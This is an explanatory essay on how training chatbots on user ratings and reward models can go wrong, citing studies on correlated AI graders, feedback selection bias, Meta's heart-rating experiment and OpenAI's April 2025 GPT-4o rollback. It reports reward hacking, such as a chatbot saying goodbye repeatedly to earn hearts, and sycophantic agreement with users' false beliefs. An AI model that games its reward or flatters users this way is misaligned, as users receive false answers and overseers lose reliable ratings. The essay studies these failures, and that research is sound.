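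The theorem implies that a company with many ratings should spend money on informing users rather than on collecting more ratings. In Condorcet's version, better-informed voters only bring the crowd to certainty sooner, and enough extra voters would do the same. In this theorem, information can turn a misleading case into an easy one, which raises the limit on the crowd's accuracy. If showing users the relevant tax rule did this for 5 percent of all cases, the limit in the first example would rise from 80 to 85 percent. Going from a thousand ratings to a billion would barely improve the crowd's accuracy.

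### Whether AI graders add independent votes

A company could also look for raters who don't share users' weaknesses. Developers already use language models to grade responses, and a model isn't affected by whether the man who missed his partner's birthday dinner is told he did nothing wrong. But using several models instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models, all now old, from seven companies. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The formula used to calculate this gives a limit of about 2.6 independent votes, however many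 similar models are added.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

Using models from different companies hardly helped. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation, and giving more weight to the accurate models improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Kohli also had the models choose the better of two responses, which is closer to what a reward model does. The nine models were again worth two effective votes, and their majority was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared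 with 95.5 percent for the best single model.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on such sentence tasks. This comparison favors people, because the answer key was the majority answer of human annotators. If most annotators shared a misconception, it counted as the correct answer, and a model that avoided it counted as wrong.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found a similar pattern among 28 AI models that checked factual claims, math solutions, computer programs and answers based on common misconceptions. Asking one model the same question three times was almost useless because it nearly always repeated its mistakes. Open-weight models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6 in their underlying judgments, which is usually higher than the correlation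 between votes. In Li and Hai's simplest statistical model, if graders have that correlation and are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote would still be wrong about 14 percent of the time, even with an unlimited number of graders.

Unanimous graders therefore deserve less trust than they seem to. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how much disagreement to expect from independent advisers. If 20 advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two will disagree with it in about 61 percent of cases. If a panel disagrees much less than this, and neither easy questions nor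 differences in the members' ability explain it, their errors probably share a cause. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments in which participants often treated correlated signals as independent.

Neither Kohli nor Li and Hai measured whether graders make the same errors as users. For this purpose, that matters more than whether graders make the same errors as each other. A grader that looks up the tax rules could catch the laptop mistake that the freelancers missed. But it reads the same persuasive reply, and if developers trained it on human ratings, it may have learned the same preference for agreement. Adding a first grader might help a company a good deal, even if a ninth would add very little.

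### The surprisingly popular answer

A crowd's answers can sometimes reveal the truth even when the majority is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others get this wrong, so they too expect a lot of yes votes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the rule selects it even if most people vote yes.

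The reasoning behind the rule assumes that people know roughly how the vote would go if the statement were true and how it would go if it were false. Suppose 90 percent would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 percent would say yes if it weren't. Anyone unsure whether it is the capital will predict a figure between 65 and 90 percent, so the average prediction will also fall in that range. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual figure is 65 percent, which is below the average prediction. The true answer is therefore the only one that can get more votes than predicted, even though "yes" wins a majority in both situations.

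Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting. It needs no record of people's past votes, unlike Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

Suppose a company showed the shop owner's two possible replies to a large group, and 60 percent preferred the compliment. Those who chose the compliment expected 80 percent of people to do the same, and those who chose the correction expected 65 percent to choose the compliment. The average prediction for the compliment is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 65 = 74 percent. Only 60 percent chose the compliment, so the correction is surprisingly popular, and the rule selects it.

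This would require much more of users than a thumbs-up does. They would have to answer a second, harder question about people they have never met. Many would also have to judge the same pair of replies, which rarely happens in ordinary use. Some would need to know both that the margin is wrong and that other people will miss it. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described sycophantic advice as objective, so people who recognize flattery may not realize how well it works on others. If nobody notices that the margin is wrong, the rule has no correct judgment to recover.

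The rule also needs a question with a right answer. If the solemn retirement poem is more popular than people expected, they may just have misjudged each other's taste. The most practical use would be a small audit of factual replies. A company could show a few hundred people some replies that users rated highly, each alongside a competing reply, and ask both questions. An expert could then check the cases where the surprisingly popular reply lost the vote.

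## Whose ratings count, and how disagreement is averaged

Raters who made no mistakes could still push a model toward bad behavior if they didn't represent everyone it affects. Premise 4 holds that the raters, and the method of combining their ratings, represent everyone affected fairly. Some of those people never get to rate, such as the landlord whom the tenant wanted to deceive. Ratings can also misrepresent users, because users rate few conversations and a single reward has to combine the preferences of people who want different things.

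### Few conversations get a rating

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding chatbot over nine weeks. They sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6 percent. Only 2 percent of conversations included a rating.

A random sample of 200 would be large enough for a rough estimate of quality, but users decide when to rate. Sharma and colleagues caution that people who give Claude's replies a thumbs up or down are self-selected and may do so mostly when a reply was notably helpful or notably bad. Ratings also depend on the subject of the chat. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in chats where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing. A reward model trained on hearts therefore learns little about what makes a good answer to a tax question.

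Suppose 800 of 1,000 replies satisfy the user. If 1 percent of satisfied users press thumbs up and 10 percent of dissatisfied users press thumbs down, the company receives 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. Only 29 percent of the ratings are positive, although 80 percent of the replies were good. In general, if q is the share of users who are satisfied:

thumbs up / thumbs down = q / (1 − q) × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users)

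If the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings are the same for every kind of reply, they lower each reply's ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down by the same factor, and the better reply still has the higher ratio. The order can change when some replies prompt more ratings than others. Suppose the correction satisfies 80 percent of shop owners and the compliment 70 percent, but only 1 percent of owners satisfied with the correction press thumbs up, compared with 3 percent of those satisfied with the compliment. If 5 percent of dissatisfied owners press thumbs down in both cases, 44 percent of the correction's ratings are positive and 58 percent of the compliment's, so the compliment scores higher even though it satisfies fewer owners and every rating is sincere.

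Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem using a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. They treated those scores as the truth and simulated users whose decision to rate a response depended on its topic and on whether they were satisfied. The unadjusted share of positive ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points.

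They then tried to correct the estimate by grouping conversations by topic and weighting each topic by its share of all conversations, not just rated ones. The estimate was still off by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough figures for how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave ratings reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

The extra figures are necessary because very different levels of quality can produce the same ratings. If 1,000 conversations produce 10 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, perhaps half the users were satisfied and 2 percent of each group rated. Or perhaps 80 percent were satisfied, and dissatisfied users were four times as likely to rate. Morandi and Viswanathan think a company can take the missing figures from its own feedback channel. However, thumbs counts depend on both users' willingness to rate and the quality of the replies, so surveying a random sample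 of users, including those who never rate, would be safer.

The design of the feedback form also influences who responds. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that ask for feedback on AI features. Common problems were forms that were hard to find, unclear wording and little attention to what users would gain by responding. People who respond anyway may not be typical users. People can also submit ratings in bad faith, to steer a model rather than to report what they thought of a reply.

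### What Meta found in its users' thumbs

Nie and colleagues report on reward models that Meta trained to predict how people would react to its AI characters. In a small study, the models that predicted thumbs up and continued conversation looked promising, mostly agreeing with the company's main reward model about which version of the chatbot was better. But the team found four biases that made them unsafe as direct training targets.

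The first bias comes from delayed feedback. Users often don't rate a clarifying question, but they do rate the concrete answer that follows. A chatbot that asks the freelancer how much she uses her laptop for work may get no rating for the question, even though a correct answer depends on it. The reward model then learns to score long answers above useful questions.

Users also tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where replies often contain pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night". The user may be thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the reward model's training data attaches the thumbs-up to the farewell. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

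Another bias arises because the ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings fairly well from the type of conversation, without learning what makes one reply better than another.

Finally, the reward models put too much weight on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation. Someone who has just written that they love the chatbot's story is likely to give the next reply a thumbs-up even if it is mediocre.

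Nie and colleagues give no figures for the size of these biases, but none of them requires a user to misjudge anything. A user who doesn't rate a clarifying question and then gives the answer a thumbs-up has behaved sensibly. The problem arises when training treats the missing rating as information about the question.

The twelfth version of the company's model, V12, made the company more cautious. Before releasing a version, the team had a reward model compare its responses with the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65 percent of these comparisons. V12 won 70.7 percent on conversations from users, but only 43.7 percent on conversations from internal testing. In a week-long live test, V12 hardly changed how regularly people used the characters (up 0.05 percent). Engagement depth, which measures how much people used the characters if they used them at all, fell by 2.9 percent,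 whereas V11 had raised it by 18.2 percent.

The 70.7 percent win rate came from a preference reward model that Meta had trained on annotators' comparisons, not from a model of users' thumbs ratings. V12 therefore shows that a high reward model score can accompany a worse product, but it doesn't show that thumbs ratings caused the failure. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the user conversations behind the reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65 percent, or a wide gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning.

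They cite both V12 and the four biases as reasons for using thumbs up and continued conversation only to help select training examples. For each prompt, a chatbot writes several responses, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The thumbs model can influence which of these responses is chosen, but the chatbot isn't trained directly to increase the predicted number of thumbs up.

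Ranking should also weaken two of the biases. All the candidates answer the same prompt in the same conversation, so any effect of the conversation type or the earlier messages on the score should largely cancel out. But a clarifying question would still be ranked against a long answer, and a plain reply against one that ends in a warm farewell.

Meta also adjusts which conversations enter its training data. At least 10 percent must be at their first turn, and no character can supply more than 3 percent. The company balances the data by region and language as well. These rules keep the heaviest uses from dominating, but they don't make up for missing ratings from people who gave none.

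### Rating answers to one's own questions

Almost everyone who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is rating an answer to their own question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models trained on the ratings more sycophantic than they would be if other people rated the answers.

They suggest two reasons why someone might prefer a response that agrees with a false belief. The response may seem kinder or more supportive, which could also appeal to an outsider. Or the rater may share the belief and prefer the response that confirms it. The question's writer is especially likely to hold the belief it expresses, so having someone else rate the answer should weaken this second effect.

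The contrast between Arena and Community Alignment in *From Preference Data to Personalization* fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, and Shapira and colleagues don't test it. A direct test would collect questions with two answers each and randomly assign either the person who asked or a stranger to choose between them.

Even if the conjecture is right, strangers aren't always the better raters, because they may know less about the situation or share the user's misconception.

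### Disagreement that isn't error

So far, a better sample of raters would help. It wouldn't settle what to do when raters disagree because they need different things.

Companies often treat disagreement as noise. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of responses, then tested reward models against their choices. When they used one randomly selected annotator's choice for each pair, training barely improved the main type of reward model, whose accuracy stayed at about 59 to 60 percent. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67 to about 71 percent. The unanimous pairs are a cleaner test, but they leave out cases where people's preferences differ.

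*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. Users vote on whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves most students a little reading, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

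To put numbers on this, suppose response A leaves out the grant and response B mentions it. Compared with B, A makes 60 percent of students better off by 1 and 40 percent worse off by 5. If everyone votes for what is better for them, A wins by 60 to 40. The average effect of choosing A is:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

Nobody has voted mistakenly or influenced anyone else, and every student may have voted. Collecting more votes would only make A's victory more certain.

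The votes also don't measure how much each person gains or loses. If the 40 percent lost only 1 from response A, the average effect would be 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and A would be the better choice, but the vote would still be 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when people always vote for what they prefer and the data doesn't identify the groups behind the votes, no method can always rank responses by their average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons.

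A company that claims its training serves users overall needs at least some reason to think users benefit on average. This holds even though average benefit is only one possible standard of fairness, and calculating it requires measuring one student's inconvenience and another's lost grant on the same scale.

### Hidden groups and the Borda count

When a company trains one reward model on everyone's votes, some things that affect a vote, such as a student's family income, aren't part of the model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these hidden context. They prove that standard preference learning combines the votes of hidden groups by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. With unlimited data and every pair of responses equally likely to appear, the response with the higher Borda count gets the higher reward.

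The Borda count can choose a different winner from a majority vote. Suppose the chatbot also writes response C, which spends half its length on the grant. The 60 percent who don't need the grant prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 percent prefer B to C and C to A. The votes for each response are then:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaves out the grant | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
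| B: mentions it briefly | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: discusses it at length | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both other responses, yet B gets the highest reward. This is good for the poorer students, but it happens only because C was among the responses. If C had instead been a clumsier version of A that everyone liked less than A, A would have had the highest Borda count. The reward thus depends on which drafts the chatbot happened to show, and it doesn't reflect some students' loss of 5 in either case.

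Hidden differences do little harm in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks responses by their average benefit if individual departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with the exception of some unusual distributions. Changes in mood might roughly meet these conditions, but reactions to a mention of the Pell Grant don't, because it divides students far more sharply than most content does.

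More generally, the Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than an average would. That hurts students who badly need information about the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this lower weight can also be a safeguard, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How far the average can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit preference training can lose in the worst case. They give each response a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and define:

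distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example, suppose A is worth 0.2 to each of the 60 percent, B is worth 1 to each of the 40 percent, and neither option is worth anything to the other group. This keeps the stakes in the same proportion as before. A's average utility is 0.12 and B's is 0.40, so a method that chooses A has a distortion of about 3.3 here.

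Gölz and colleagues don't assume that people always vote for what they prefer. In their model, each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B)))

As before, a higher β means more consistent votes. Some inconsistency helps because the vote then partly reflects how strongly people feel. People with weak preferences sometimes vote against their preference, while people with a lot at stake rarely do. With β at 5, the majority in the example votes for A only 73 percent of the time, and A loses the overall vote with 44 percent. With β at 10, the majority votes for A 88 percent of the time, and A wins with 53 percent.

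Even so, votes don't carry enough information to guarantee the best result. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion lower than:

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

In their proof, Gölz and colleagues imagine that one response is worth 1 to a small minority and nothing to everyone else, while every other response is worth a tiny amount to the majority. They choose the size of the minority so that every comparison splits evenly. The minority's preferred response has an average utility D times as high as any other, but the even splits make it impossible to identify from the data.

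Ordinary RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most D², and for large β it can be at least about β.

| β | Chance of voting for a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
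| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 25 |

With the penalty, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with β. Suppose most votes compare responses A and B with a popular third response, C, which the starting model almost never writes. A slightly benefits most users, while B greatly benefits a tiny minority. Both usually lose to C, but the minority's strong support can give B a slightly higher win rate and therefore a higher reward. The penalty keeps the model from switching to C, so training moves it to B, although A has a much higher average utility.

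This case depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model tends to write. User feedback may be less prone to this mismatch, because users mostly rate what the current model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case is without this mismatch.

These bounds describe the worst possible populations of users, so they don't show how much benefit real chatbots lose. The same mathematics applies to Arena's rankings, which also come from fitting a single reward to votes from people with different tasks and tastes. A lower-ranked model could in theory be several times as useful on average as the top-ranked one. The rankings depend on which models Arena pairs, so Gölz and colleagues are particularly concerned that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

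There is some evidence that averages hide real differences. Frik and colleagues summarize the PRISM survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries, in which rankings of 21 models varied with the person, the context and the group, and average scores hid the preferences of minority groups.

### Modeling the spread of preferences

One alternative is to estimate how much people disagree about a response as well as how much they like it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model gives each response a range of possible rewards. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the predicted vote is:

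P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ turns the result into a probability, much as σ does in the Bradley-Terry model. A large s suggests that people judge the response differently for reasons missing from the data.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The combined data given to the reward model didn't identify which instruction each annotator had followed, but the method still detected the mixture. The responses accounted for 89 percent of the variation in estimated rewards in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when the two were combined.

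They then looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25 percent of these prompts. Another version of the new method did so for 32 percent at first. When the researchers scored each response by the low end of its range, the figure fell to 13 percent, and the model remained as good at recognizing helpful answers.

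Scoring responses by the low end of their range of scores works well here because one group of annotators was looking for harm. But a wide range shows that people disagree without showing who is right or how much anyone would lose. If half of shop owners resent a correction, its scores will also vary widely, and low-end scoring will mark it down. The method also learns from the same comparisons as before, so it can't always recover the average benefit.

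### Choosing a voting rule

A reward model already acts as a voting rule, so a company could deliberately choose a better rule. Gölz and colleagues favor Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that, on average, no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. Its distortion never exceeds D, the lowest limit any method can guarantee. This remains true with the penalty and no matter which responses people compare.

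However, D can still be large. With only two responses, this rule chooses the majority's favorite, so it too would leave out the Pell Grant if students voted consistently. Gölz and colleagues note that a more elaborate rule might do better if each user made several comparisons, because patterns in one person's votes could reveal which group they belong to. That would require a company to keep each user's votes together instead of pooling them anonymously.

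A company could also ask people how much better one response is than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's actual utilities, rather than their votes, recovers the average utility. But nobody can observe those utilities directly. One student's 8 out of 10 may mean the same as another's 5, and a single person's scale can shift, as it did for the annotator who gave the same polite reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. Students who expected the company to average their scores would also have a reason to exaggerate.

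### Giving different users different answers

Personalization avoids the vote. If the chatbot knew which students needed the grant, it could give A to the 60 percent and B to the 40 percent. Compared with giving everyone B, the average effect would be 0.6 × 1 = +0.6 instead of −1.4. When people simply have different needs or tastes, this is clearly better than giving everyone the same answer.

But a chatbot can also adapt to a user's false beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* measured this with 3,298 messages, each written to invite undeserved agreement with a particular fictional person. The researchers gave the messages to 14 models, most of them now superseded, with and without a paragraph describing that person. Placing the description directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model,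 by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

A description of a different person had little effect, so the increase didn't come just from adding a profile. A long conversation about math, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Long conversations that revealed someone's personality or circumstances raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when someone else was asking. The profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the message.

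These figures come from invented people and messages designed to provoke agreement, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. But *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models often agree more when given a user's earlier conversations.

Personalization requires a company to decide which disagreements reflect different needs and which reflect mistakes, and it can't tell them apart from ratings alone. A student asking about a grant and a freelancer hoping to deduct her whole laptop may both press thumbs up when they get the answer they want. Personalization also doesn't help people outside the conversation, since a chatbot tailored to a tenant who wants a fake payslip would produce one.

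*From Preference Data to Personalization* suggests that chatbots may need to leave out or rewrite a user's profile when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. A student's family income should affect whether the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant, but a freelancer's opinion of what the tax rules ought to be shouldn't affect what it tells her the rules are.

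## What happens when a model is trained to earn ratings

Suppose users judged a chatbot's current responses well, made mistakes that were unrelated to one another, and fairly represented everyone the chatbot affects. Training on their ratings could still go wrong, because it changes the responses they have to judge. Premise 5 holds that the first four premises remain true of the new responses. This can fail because training favors whatever earns high ratings, including things that were too rare in the old responses for anyone to notice. For example, if one response in a thousand contains flattery that users can't resist, the flattery barely affects how well they judge the chatbot's responses on average, but training can make it common.

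### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira and colleagues calculate how training on a reward changes the share of responses that agree with a user's false belief. They assume that training finds the best possible trade-off between a high reward and the penalty for departing from the starting model. The result has a simple form:

new probability of a response = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the response's reward, and β is the strength of optimization, which increases as the penalty gets lighter. This β is unrelated to the consistency of votes. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training thus weights each response by e^(βr), which grows exponentially with its reward.

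Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then:

change in the share of agreeing responses = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing responses have higher weights, on average, than its corrections. The same formula works for any other trait, such as length or a cheerful tone.

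When optimization is weak, the change is approximately:

β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

The starting share of agreeing responses is p, and the reward gap is the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of corrections. Under weak optimization, agreement increases if the gap is positive and decreases if it is negative.

Suppose 30 percent of a model's initial responses agree with a false belief. For simplicity, suppose also that every agreeing response has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. In the Bradley-Terry model, an agreeing response would then win 62 percent of the votes against a correction. The table shows how often the model agrees after training in this case and two others.

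| Votes for the agreeing response | Reward gap | Strength 1 | Strength 4 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | +0.5 | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 55% | +0.2 | 34% | 49% | 76% |
| 38% | −0.5 | 21% | 5% | 0.3% |

When 62 percent of votes favor undeserved agreement over a correction, strong optimization produces a model that agrees almost always, rather than 62 percent of the time. The vote share in the middle row is close to the share that Arena's visitors gave to undeserved agreement. In the bottom row, where users prefer the correction, the same process nearly eliminates undeserved agreement.

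The result also depends on the starting model. If only one response in a thousand agrees with the false belief, training with a gap of 0.5 raises the share to 0.7 percent at strength 4 and 13 percent at strength 10. A model that almost always answers correctly at the start is therefore fairly safe under moderate training, but strong optimization can make it agree with the false belief much more often.

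The average gap can also be a poor guide once optimization is more than very weak. Suppose users compare agreeing responses with corrections. In nine pairs out of ten, the agreeing response is subtle and wins 60 percent of the votes, which implies a reward advantage of 0.41. In the tenth, it is so fawning that it wins only 1 percent, a disadvantage of 4.6. The average gap is:

0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 = −0.09

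On average, then, the reward favors correction, but training removes the fawning responses first and keeps the subtly flattering ones. Agreement rises from 30 to 37 percent at strength 1 and reaches 66 percent at strength 4. Users' dislike of crude flattery doesn't protect them from flattery they fail to recognize.

### How often the reward favors a false belief

To find out how common positive reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken guess or an objection from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, the researchers had language models write 64 replies that endorsed the user's view and 64 that stuck to the facts. They then scored all the replies with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

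The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?"

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They drew several responses to each prompt from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more responses applies more optimization pressure. Where the gap favored agreement, this made the selected response more likely to be sycophantic. On the other 60 to 70 percent of prompts, it made sycophancy less likely, so selecting by a reward learned from human votes made the model more truthful.

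The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, fewer than the ones companies use. The researchers had told the models to support the user, so the agreeing replies may also have sounded warmer, and a preference for that tone could account for part of the gap. The selection test's result is harder to explain this way, because its responses came from a different model under ordinary conditions.

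### A correction that needs a detector

If the reward gap is the problem, a company could cancel it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs:

corrected reward = r − λA, where λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the agreeing responses, and m₀ is its average among the corrections. In the example with a gap of 0.5, λ is 0.5 at every strength, and agreement stays at 30 percent. The researchers prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training. They haven't tested it on a model, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

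The correction only returns the model to where it started, so a model that began by agreeing 30 percent of the time still does. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to identify the user's belief as false. A reply to the shop owner might polish the paragraph and leave the wrong margin in place, and it is unclear whether that counts as agreement. A detector that misses such replies would penalize open endorsement but leave silent endorsement with its full reward, so training would favor silence. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

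### Hearts and goodbyes

The experiment with hearts on Meta's chatbot shows this kind of amplification in a product. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because users who sent it were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A new user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs up. These are only correlations, and people who enjoy a chatbot are likely both to send hearts and to come back.

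The three versions differed only in the weight that training gave to predicted hearts:

| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher weight. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would prefer the original version over the lower-weight version about 52 percent of the time, and over the higher-weight version about 56 percent of the time.

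The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Responses did not get longer. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts also ended responses with about half as many follow-up questions.

People often send a heart as they leave, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The original chatbot usually said goodbye when a conversation was ending, perhaps happily, but after training it also said goodbye when there had been no such conversation. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting. In another, a user types gibberish and the version with the higher weight says goodbye again and again.

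Engineers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward measures quality. It is a typical result of over-optimization, in which training keeps raising a score after the score no longer tracks what it is meant to measure.

The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts, however. Even if a farewell doubled a response's chance of a heart, two percent more responses with one would raise the total by only about 2 percent, compared with the 28 percent in the live test. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. Users did give more hearts, as the reward model had predicted, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't have helped. Meta's V12, by contrast, got a high score from a reward model that didn't carry over to live use.

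It is harder to decide whether the warmer tone was an improvement. Some users of a companionship feature may want a more affectionate companion. But the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes penalized correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against correct refusals, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to offset it.

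Warmth itself may also make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models for a warm style raised their rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user stated a belief. The researchers trained directly for warmth, not for ratings, but if ratings favor warmth, training on them could increase errors even when no user has knowingly rewarded a false answer.

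### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta found its reward hacking in an experiment, while OpenAI found a similar problem after releasing an update to everyone. OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it had noticed a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model had flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

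The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made better use of memory, and included fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how amplification could cause that. Suppose the main reward favors correction over agreement by 0.3, and each of three changes shifts the balance toward agreement by 0.15. If the model starts at 30 percent agreement and the optimization strength is 10, training without any of the changes reduces agreement to 2 percent. With one change the result is 9 percent, with two it is 30 percent, and with all three it is 66 percent. An engineer who tested each change separately would see a model that still usually corrects people, even though the three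 changes together produce one that usually agrees with them.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in live tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against favorable numbers. It released the model and later called that the wrong decision.

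OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, wrote that each change "may have played a part", and said that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was general. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account compares the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal, which would be necessary to measure that signal's effect.

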